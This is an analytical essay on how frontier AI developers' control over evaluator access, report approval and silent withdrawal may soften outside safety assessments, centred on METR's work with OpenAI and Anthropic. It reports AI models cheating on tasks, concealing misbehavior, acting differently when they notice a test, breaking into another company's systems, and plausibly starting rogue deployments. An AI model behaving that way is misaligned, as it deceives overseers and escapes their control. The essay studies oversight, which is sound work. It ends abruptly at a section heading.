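# The tradeoff between evaluator access to frontier AI models and evaluator candor

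## What AI developers give outside evaluators, and what they can withhold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train such models, and each decides who can use its models before they are released to the public. Outside evaluators, whether private or governmental, must ask the developer for access if they want to test, for example, whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer can refuse, or it can attach conditions, such as limiting testing to a few days, restricting the connection, or requiring the right to read the report first. An evaluator that displeases a developer may be denied access next time. This could make evaluators less candid, meaning less ready to report their findings, favorable or not, as strongly as the evidence warrants.

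Stock analysts similarly depended on company managers for information until Regulation FD, a US rule in force since October 2000, barred listed companies from giving important news to selected market professionals and investors before everyone else. An equal-access rule for AI would require developers to offer all qualified evaluators, or the public, whatever they gave one evaluator. Whether that would make safety assessments better or worse depends on what evaluators gain from access and how their dependence on developers might distort their reports.

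### What evaluators look for, and who they are

Most evaluations before release look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at planning laboratory work with pathogens. Others try to break a model's safeguards or look at what it tends to do unprompted, such as whether it deceives its supervisors. Developers do most of this testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks, and found that 68% were internal. It describes outside evaluation as thin, with the same evaluators recurring from one developer to the next.

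Outside evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own over long tasks; Apollo Research, which specializes in deception by AI models; and SecureBio, which covers biological risks. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do similar work for governments. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives their reasons for allowing this testing in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add independent methods and expertise, "where appropriate".

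How much evaluators depend on the developer varies with the job they do. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at Redwood Research, a group that has reviewed developers' safety arguments, separates generating facts from analyzing evidence. A team that runs its own hacking test on a model generates a fact. A team that judges whether a developer's case for a model's safety is sound analyzes evidence, most of which the developer produced. For instance, when OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to review the methods and results, since few of them had the computing infrastructure to repeat the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. Such reviews are valuable, but the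 reviewers mostly see what the developer shows them.

### What access consists of

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about the model, and time.

Developers can give evaluators black-box, grey-box or white-box access to a model. An evaluator with black-box access sends the model prompts and reads its outputs, which sometimes include the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, and allows further training of the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access adds the activations (the numbers inside the network as it works) and the gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the network).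 Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine the depth of model access with the information and time evaluators are given.

| Level | Model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, chain of thought, versions without safety training or filters | Topics included in and excluded from training data, the standing instructions given to the model, the developer's assertions about its internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
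| AL2 | All of AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's data, word probabilities and sampling controls | Adds tool configurations and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients and the safety filters themselves | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

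The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to provide "appropriate" access but does not define the word, and the levels are an attempt to do so. Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2 access. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Developers have often fallen short even of AL1. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In July 2026, testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that some of them now had days where they used to have weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection with other testers, and its usage cap was too low for them to finish large evaluations before release.

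The length and depth of evaluators' access affect what they find. An evaluator with a week can find obvious faults but usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so shallow access tends to produce false negatives, where dangerous capabilities go undetected. It can also produce false alarms, and Charnock and colleagues expect longer testing to reduce both.

Deeper access can reveal behavior that an evaluator would otherwise miss. Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, as it worked. When they removed the passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that ordinary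 black-box access doesn't allow anyone to edit a model's reasoning. An evaluator limited to queries would therefore have seen the 13.2% rate and had no good way to know it was low.

Apollo Research has an interest here, since it is asking for more access. But the numbers are hard to dismiss, and Anthropic found something similar when it examined the activations of its own Claude Mythos Preview. The activations showed signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the written reasoning showed test awareness in 0.8%.

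The three-way division of access leaves out staff. Some risks depend on how a company runs a model internally, such as whether its monitors cover every use or what employees do when a model misbehaves. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer, as METR's now do at Anthropic. Embedded evaluators have at least some of the access employees have, and Apollo Research argues that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's.

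Developers have good reasons to withhold some access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's architecture, a version without safety training could assist a real cyberattack, and evaluators who visit several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues believe existing safeguards can address most of these problems. Still, outsiders can infer very little from a refusal, because a developer worried about leaks and one worried about the findings would both refuse.

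### How dependence could bend a report

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said. Short testing windows and limited connections seemed to Chan to be "downstream of this problem". This account deserves weight because it comes from someone who did the work, but Chan didn't say how many reports were milder than they should have been, or by how much.

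Harsher testimony is secondhand. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, writes that unnamed insiders fear losing access if they publicly oppose AI companies. The essay's anecdotes warrant caution because it argues that outside evaluation is harmful and may deserve to be stopped altogether. However, one commenter who disagreed with most of the essay thought the point about losing access was its better criticism.

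An evaluator can depend on AI developers even if it takes no money from them. Payment is still a real concern. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever their results, and some decline. METR is funded by donations, and Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that it has not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. But METR does accept access to the developers' models and free use of them, without which it couldn't do much of its work.

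Evaluators depend on developers for access, and the simplest way this can distort the public record is through the developer's choice of evaluators, even if no one is dishonest. Suppose two evaluators are equally candid, but one has stricter standards and writes harsher reports. If the developer invites only the milder one back, the published findings become milder even though each report is honest. Developers can also give some evaluators different access than others. For GPT-5, OpenAI let several organizations see the model's chain of thought directly, and it gave models with and without safeguards to groups testing cyber and biological risks. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons for each of these decisions, but the decisions were still its own, regardless of who paid the evaluators.

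An evaluator can soften its own report without anyone at the developer asking. Someone drafting the report thinks about next year's access and picks a gentler verb, or moves an awkward result into an appendix. A rule against fees doesn't remove this incentive, which is the chance to keep doing the work. Evaluators probably differ a good deal in how strongly it affects them. Buck says Redwood isn't very dependent on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

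A developer may also control what an evaluator publishes, and when. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work. They treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself as confidential. OpenAI says the review checks confidentiality and factual accuracy. Even if the evaluator writes candidly, the review may cut findings or delay them until after the release they might have influenced. A developer may also be able to withdraw from an assessment before publication without the public learning of it, as METR allowed in its four-company pilot of early 2026. Readers then see only the assessments that developers were willing to finish. Unpaid evaluators are as exposed to these controls as paid ones.

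The last route is through hiring and personal relationships. Barnes notes that METR competes directly with developers for staff. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points to an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company.

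Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1, the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Its employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It doesn't cover job offers or past jobs, even one that ended last month. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months. A policy against taking developers' funds doesn't cover a future salary, because that money would go to an individual, later and perhaps never.

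The defense of evaluators' ties to developers is that the field is small and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judge its models. That seems right, though incomplete. A marriage or a job change shows that an evaluator had a reason to be lenient, but showing that the evaluator was lenient takes further evidence.

Evaluators have tried to write rules against some of these pressures. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment "or other reward" that depends on their findings. A broad reading of "other reward" would include a promise of future access. But a developer can invite some evaluators back and not others without promising anything, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 has no way to deal with this.

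### Telling caution from good news

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an unusually frank example of how hard it is for outsiders to tell when an evaluator has softened its findings. METR writes that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. Any careful researcher would do the same, but METR says this while explaining that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected its judgment calls. A reader can't tell whether a given omission was good scientific practice or tact, and the people who made the decision may not have been sure either.

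The same goes for whole reports. A mild one may mean that the model is safe, that the evaluator was cautious about what it said, or that the evaluator missed something because it had only a week and a rate-limited connection. When the conclusion rests on private evidence, outsiders can't redo the analysis to find out which. They have to infer any bias from comparisons, such as between evaluators that depend on the same developer to different degrees, or between one evaluator's reports before and after the terms of access changed.

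Comparing the reports of embedded and outside evaluators can mislead. An embedded evaluator who writes a milder report may be less candid, or may have seen safeguards that the outsider could only guess at. Developers with good news may also be the most willing to grant deep access, in which case access and favorable findings would go together even if every evaluator were entirely candid. Researchers who study stock analysts can check forecasts against the earnings a company later reports, but there is no set date for checking a warning that a model could plausibly cause a disaster. If the disaster doesn't happen, the model may have been safe, the safeguards may have worked, or luck may have prevented it.

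## METR's early model tests and its four-company pilot

METR has published unusually detailed accounts of the terms on which developers gave it access, so its history is useful for studying these pressures. In the first half of 2023, when it was still part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and didn't let it fine-tune the model (train it further on the team's own data). The final version could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems, and either improvement might have removed an obstacle that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that the team would need to fine-tune and test the final version to reach a reliable judgment.

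METR had even less control over its findings. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a 2024 statement, explains that METR had no right or responsibility to disclose what it found to anyone outside the companies. If it had found something alarming, the public would have depended on the developer to reveal it. Nobody formally expected the tests to inform the decision to release the models. METR asked readers not to think of GPT-4 or Claude as models it had "audited", and said it had never meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight.

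METR seems to have had no special access to models for about a year after its first tests, although many people in AI safety believed it had standing arrangements with the leading companies and would speak up if it saw something worrying. Developers rarely gave anyone else access before release either. In early 2024, the only recent public case of a developer sharing an unreleased model with an outside evaluator of dangerous capabilities was Google DeepMind giving Britain's AI Safety Institute minimal access. Anthropic said that working with METR had required a lot of scientific and engineering support. METR was also short of staff, but it thought developers' reluctance to share models was the bigger obstacle.

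Access has since become more common. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which let anyone download many of their models, so METR didn't need permission to test them. METR can test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic only if the company grants access.

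### What OpenAI removed from the GPT-5 report

OpenAI was offering METR much more access by August 2025, when METR evaluated GPT-5. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, Barnes, METR's chief executive, credited this access and better methods for "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models".

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how the access helped METR evaluate GPT-5. METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about reasons the test results might be misleading, and its answers made METR more confident in its measurements.

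In return, OpenAI reviewed the report before METR published it. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what the review had removed:

- further details and specific language about the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context around an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1, six days before the public report

Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight. That is believable, since a company can have ordinary commercial reasons to protect all three items. But the checklist redaction hides the exact wording of what the company told METR, so readers can't tell whether the company said it never did something or only that it never did so on purpose, which is a weaker assurance.

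OpenAI kept its right of approval in later evaluations. In November 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In June 2026, it disclosed the same requirement for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives METR's fullest explanation of these reviews (METR, 2026). METR had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not judge conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result of the review. However, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

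The understanding seems to have held, but it hasn't faced a hard test. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step beyond earlier models, and it didn't think GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. OpenAI had little reason to block either conclusion. A company's lawyers might read the contract more strictly if an evaluator concluded from confidential evidence that a model was too dangerous to release.

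The GPT-5.6 Sol report shows that METR could publish embarrassing findings under these terms. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating was frequent enough to make METR's main measurement, the time horizon, unreliable. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success. METR also reported that the model had concealed misbehavior.

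METR then called these findings "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, meaning a model that pursues dangerous goals of its own. It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring picks up ordinary cheating and OpenAI reports it, worse tendencies would probably come to light too. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection, and that a traditional evaluation before release couldn't rule this out. OpenAI had to approve the text, so a suspicious reader might take the reassurance as politeness. But because METR included the cheating, readers can judge its reasoning for themselves.

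### The terms of the 2026 pilot

The pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the period from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR examined the AI agents each company used internally, rather than a single model about to go on sale. It wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

According to METR, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication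 date, to notify them, not to ask for their approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments.

No company could veto the pilot's public report, and METR called this a "meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements. The improvement didn't apply to all of METR's later work. The GPT-5.6 Sol report, which had an approval clause, came out about a month after the pilot report.

| Evaluation | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
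|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Early versions only, no fine-tuning | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model's reasoning, answers to the assurance checklist | OpenAI reviewed the report and removed some details |
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Top internal models with raw reasoning, information on internal use and monitoring | METR, except that companies controlled their non-public facts and could withdraw silently |
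| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a version without guardrails, raw reasoning, updated answers from the pilot | OpenAI had to approve the report |

METR's access and its freedom to publish both grew between 2023 and the pilot. If evaluators simply traded candor for access, that freedom should have shrunk, so METR's history counts against the idea that a developer will give access only to an evaluator it can silence. But this is only one evaluator, and we can't tell from its formal rights how freely METR used them.

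The access also led to firmer conclusions. METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for donors, credits the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access with allowing a statement of this kind "without the caveats needed by previous projects". A report to donors tends to stress success, but an evaluator can hardly judge a company's internal monitoring without information from inside the company.

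METR was limited in how it could gather that information. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a post by the person who ran the pilot, describes how METR had to base its questions on an argument about risk that it had worked out in advance, and how each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment. METR could ask whether a model used an architecture that let it think in something other than English, and all four companies said theirs did not. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have raised questions nobody had thought of. A friend of the author compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

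Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them, and the wording of such answers can matter a lot. Monitors are less useful if a model's reasoning is only for show, so METR relied partly on statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such a statement can be true even if a company trained on its model's reasoning by accident, as several companies have reported doing.

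Confidentiality also limited who at METR could help. For months, only a very small group could see and discuss all the evidence. After the companies finished their redactions and the group could talk to more of its peers, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up. An evaluator in this position can miss things even if it is completely candid about what it saw, a problem that better terms of access might fix.

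### What METR admitted about its own judgment

METR says its need for good relationships with companies influenced the pilot's design, including the decision to let companies withdraw silently, as well as smaller decisions along the way. Money was not the reason, since METR refuses even donations from employees of frontier developers.

One of those smaller decisions was how hard to contest redactions, and METR set "a relatively high bar" for doing so. It promised to tell readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it conceded was subjective. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, though they had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims.

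This probably made the report less vivid without making it wrong. If a report says that agents sometimes deceive their users, and a company removes a striking example, the claim still stands but fewer readers will remember it. The loss is hard to measure because the public can't see the examples. METR later obtained a clearer right to tell readers about redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that, for the November 2026 assessment, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

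METR stands by its conclusions, although it left out some unflattering claims that it says were neither solid nor particularly relevant. Taken literally, this means METR dropped only claims that were both weak and peripheral. It would have kept a well-supported criticism, or a tentative one that was central to the risk.

This defense works well for the report's main conclusions but less well for its balance, because METR's admission about omissions concerns only unflattering claims. If METR held flattering claims to the same standard, the omissions were just good editing. If it kept weak praise and cut weak criticism, the report would look more favorable than the evidence warrants, even if every sentence in it were true. METR's working relationships gave it a reason to be stricter with criticism, and outsiders can't compare how it treated the two kinds of claim without seeing the drafts.

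A reader who commented on METR's summary was harsher, writing, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The reader also wrote that METR had left out unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. METR didn't quite say that; the reasons it gave were weak evidence and low relevance. But the reader seems right about bargaining power, because a company that leaves a voluntary pilot loses some goodwill, while an evaluator that loses access can't do the assessment at all.

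METR also tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". The public may have lost more from this than from the dropped claims. For instance, METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. Regulators, customers, and people considering job offers would want to know which company's system was weakest. That company would also be under more pressure to improve its system if outsiders knew.

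Avoiding such comparisons is defensible in a pilot, because the companies may not have disclosed equally much. A company that reported ten incidents could look worse than one that looked less carefully and reported two. Rankings would then penalize openness and encourage companies to disclose less next time. This argument weakens once all companies have to answer the same questions in the same detail. METR believes future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

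We should be careful about using these admissions against METR. An evaluator that softened its findings without saying so would look more independent on paper, so treating frankness as proof of bias would reward concealment. METR also published the conclusion that developers' own agents might plausibly go rogue on a small scale, which no developer would enjoy reading. The pilot shows that dependence affected METR's editorial decisions, but it gives no sign that METR changed its overall verdict.

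In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) blame the voluntary arrangement, which relies on the goodwill of a few companies, more than they blame the evaluators. They propose replacing it with licensed evaluators, public rules for access, and funding that doesn't come directly from the company under review. The terms matter even when the evaluator behaves impeccably, as the silent exit shows.

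### How silent exits skew a set of honest reports

Each company in the pilot could withdraw for any reason until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR wrote its private reports before that approval, so a company could read METR's report on it, dislike it and withdraw without the public finding out.

Suppose ten developers sign up for separate assessments, and the evaluator is always accurate and candid. It finds serious problems at four of them, and two of those four then withdraw silently. The public sees eight reports, two of which describe serious problems, and concludes that 25% of developers have them, when the true figure is 40%.

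| | Reports with no serious problems | Reports with serious problems | Share with serious problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten assessments | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| Published after two silent exits | 6 | 2 | 25% |

More generally, let *h* be the share of developers with serious problems. Let *b* be the chance that one of them withdraws, and *g* the chance that a developer without serious problems does. The expected share of published reports that describe serious problems is then roughly

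*h*(1 − *b*) / [*h*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *g*)].

In the example, *h* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *g* is 0, which gives 0.25. If *b* and *g* are equal, the formula reduces to *h*, and the published reports are representative. Withdrawals therefore distort the overall picture when bad findings make a company more likely to leave, but not when they are unrelated to the findings, as when a company pulls out because its engineers are too busy. Stock analysts can create the same distortion when they stop covering companies they think poorly of.

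Much of the harm comes from keeping withdrawals secret. If readers knew that ten developers had started and eight had finished, they could work out that between two and four of the ten had serious problems. They might also question the two that withdrew. When withdrawals are secret, readers don't know how many assessments began, so they can't correct for the missing ones.

METR's pilot produced one joint report, so if a company had left, the evidence behind the report would have changed but the number of reports would not. The report names four participants, but under these terms a fifth company could have joined and left without readers hearing of it. There is no sign that this happened, but there wouldn't be one if the company had left silently.

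The best argument for allowing silent exits is that companies might otherwise refuse to take part. Suppose that, without this option, all four developers with serious problems had expected bad reports and stayed away. The public would have seen six clean reports and no bad ones, whereas with silent exits it saw two of the four bad reports. In a voluntary system, the option can make the record more accurate if it draws in developers who would otherwise have declined, but it makes the record worse if they would have joined anyway. METR's pilot can't show which is true, because all four companies received the same offer.

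A company's option to leave silently can also affect a report even if no company uses it. An evaluator that knows a company can leave has a reason to accept a disputed redaction, because losing one example is better than losing everything the company has shared. This could explain METR's high bar for contesting redactions, even if METR wasn't timid, since each objection risked ending a company's participation while it could still leave. The risk would have been greatest with the company that had the worst findings against it, because it had the most to gain by leaving.

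## METR's reviews and embedded work at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a better test of whether METR's judgment changed as its access grew than the four-company pilot, which produced only one report and so can't show a change. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed four of Anthropic's written arguments that the risk from its models was low, and from August to October 2026 METR staff worked inside the company. The evaluator and the developer stayed the same while the access deepened, so if more access makes METR more lenient, the later reviews should be milder than the earlier ones.

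The later reviews are harsher, if anything. But the comparison is rough, because Anthropic's models became much more capable over those 13 months, and the first two reviews dealt with sabotage by a model while the last two dealt with models that automate research and development. A harsher review might reflect a weaker argument or a more dangerous model rather than a bolder evaluator.

| Review | Private material METR saw | Verdict on risk | Main objection | What readers couldn't see |
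|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers, staff interviews | Very low | The model might pursue bad ends without writing its reasoning down | Short technical passages |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Very low but not negligible | Weak evidence about the model's goals and the limits of its abilities | Five passages |
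| May 2026 | Further non-public material, some of it from an earlier review | Very low | Anthropic's evidence didn't support its conclusion | Internal tests, monitoring and full survey results |
| November 2026 | Private version of the report, extensive internal data | Low | The models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold | Any non-public information Anthropic chose to redact |

### The two sabotage reviews

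Anthropic defines sabotage as actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research or planting hidden flaws in code. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its unredacted report, sample data from its alignment tests, and a critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used with OpenAI. It followed up on some of the answers, asking how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what Anthropic had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of a model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish the answers.

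METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It disagreed mainly with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never had to appear in its chain of thought. It considered this unlikely and lowered its confidence only slightly.

An earlier draft of this review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the published version lists 12, three of them significant. METR explains that Anthropic revised its report to address many of the issues and answered others in conversation or in writing. The drop could mean that Anthropic persuaded METR to soften its criticism, but it could also mean that the review got Anthropic to fix its argument. At least one fix is visible. METR asked Anthropic to summarize the redacted material on how far Opus 4's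 capabilities exceeded those of an earlier model, and Anthropic added some of this to the public version.

The next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published two reviews of it, one of the text Anthropic shared on February 11 and one of a March 3 revision. In the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but had two major disagreements with Anthropic's reasoning. The model might have behaved well only because it noticed the tests, and METR knew of minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. Anthropic had also given little evidence of what the model *couldn't* do, relying mainly on a small survey of its employees. METR marked itself "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four key claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

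METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This was frank, and it also shows how late the review came, since METR was relying partly on evidence from a release that an earlier review might have informed.

METR labeled the points where private correspondence had led it to drop or downgrade an objection. It withdrew one complaint after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused less safety research than earlier models. Readers have to take that explanation on trust. But METR also used private correspondence to criticize Anthropic. Anthropic had told METR about methodological problems in its own experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. These problems meant the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR wrote that this made it slightly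 less worried about that ability. It added, though an evaluator trying to please Anthropic could have left this out, that it was also slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic withheld five passages from the public, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought all five redactions were defensible, but it found that one of the four intellectual property redactions covered text that was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. METR also said that the redacted text hadn't greatly influenced its conclusions, so readers of the public report could follow most of METR's reasoning.

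### May 2026: poor evidence for a conclusion METR shared

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that section of the report in May and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

Much of the problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought it was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself, which might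 be dangerous too.

METR said it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

These two findings are consistent. A restaurant that keeps no temperature records may still serve safe food, and an inspector who has tested the food can report both facts. How reassuring the verdict is depends on whether we want an evaluator to estimate a model's danger or to judge whether the developer justified its claim. On the first question, METR gave its honest estimate for Opus 4.6 and the reasons for it. On the second, it found that Anthropic had not justified its claim when it made it, and evidence that turned up after the model's release doesn't change that. METR put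 both answers prominently in its summary. Still, Anthropic could quote the sentence "METR agrees the risk is very low", and the finding of inadequate evidence carried no penalty.

METR again published two versions of its review. In the original, METR judged the report as it received it, and in the updated version, it took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends using the original.

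That recommendation matters because, if METR had kept only the updated review, Anthropic could have corrected its report and later readers would have found a better report and a review written to match it, with no sign of how weak the first version was. In May, the original criticism stayed on the record, but something like this is hard to rule out for October 2025, when the published review reflected Anthropic's corrections.

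Anthropic's February report had no marked redactions for METR to comment on, but it wasn't especially open. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey that it only summarized. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A developer can keep evidence from the public by never putting it in the report, which leaves no redaction for a reviewer to object to.

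### The private version of the August report

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, kept its rating for automated research at "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found "noticeably less conviction", partly because the models now did too well on Anthropic's best tests for the scores to be very informative. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but didn't, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of a larger study it had begun inside the company.

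METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by that date.

METR had seen a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the public version described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

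The public statement wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but only people with the private version could know how close the number was until METR disclosed it. METR could easily have left out this small criticism of the wording to preserve good relations. It had dropped some weak criticisms in the pilot, but it included this one, which was solid.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

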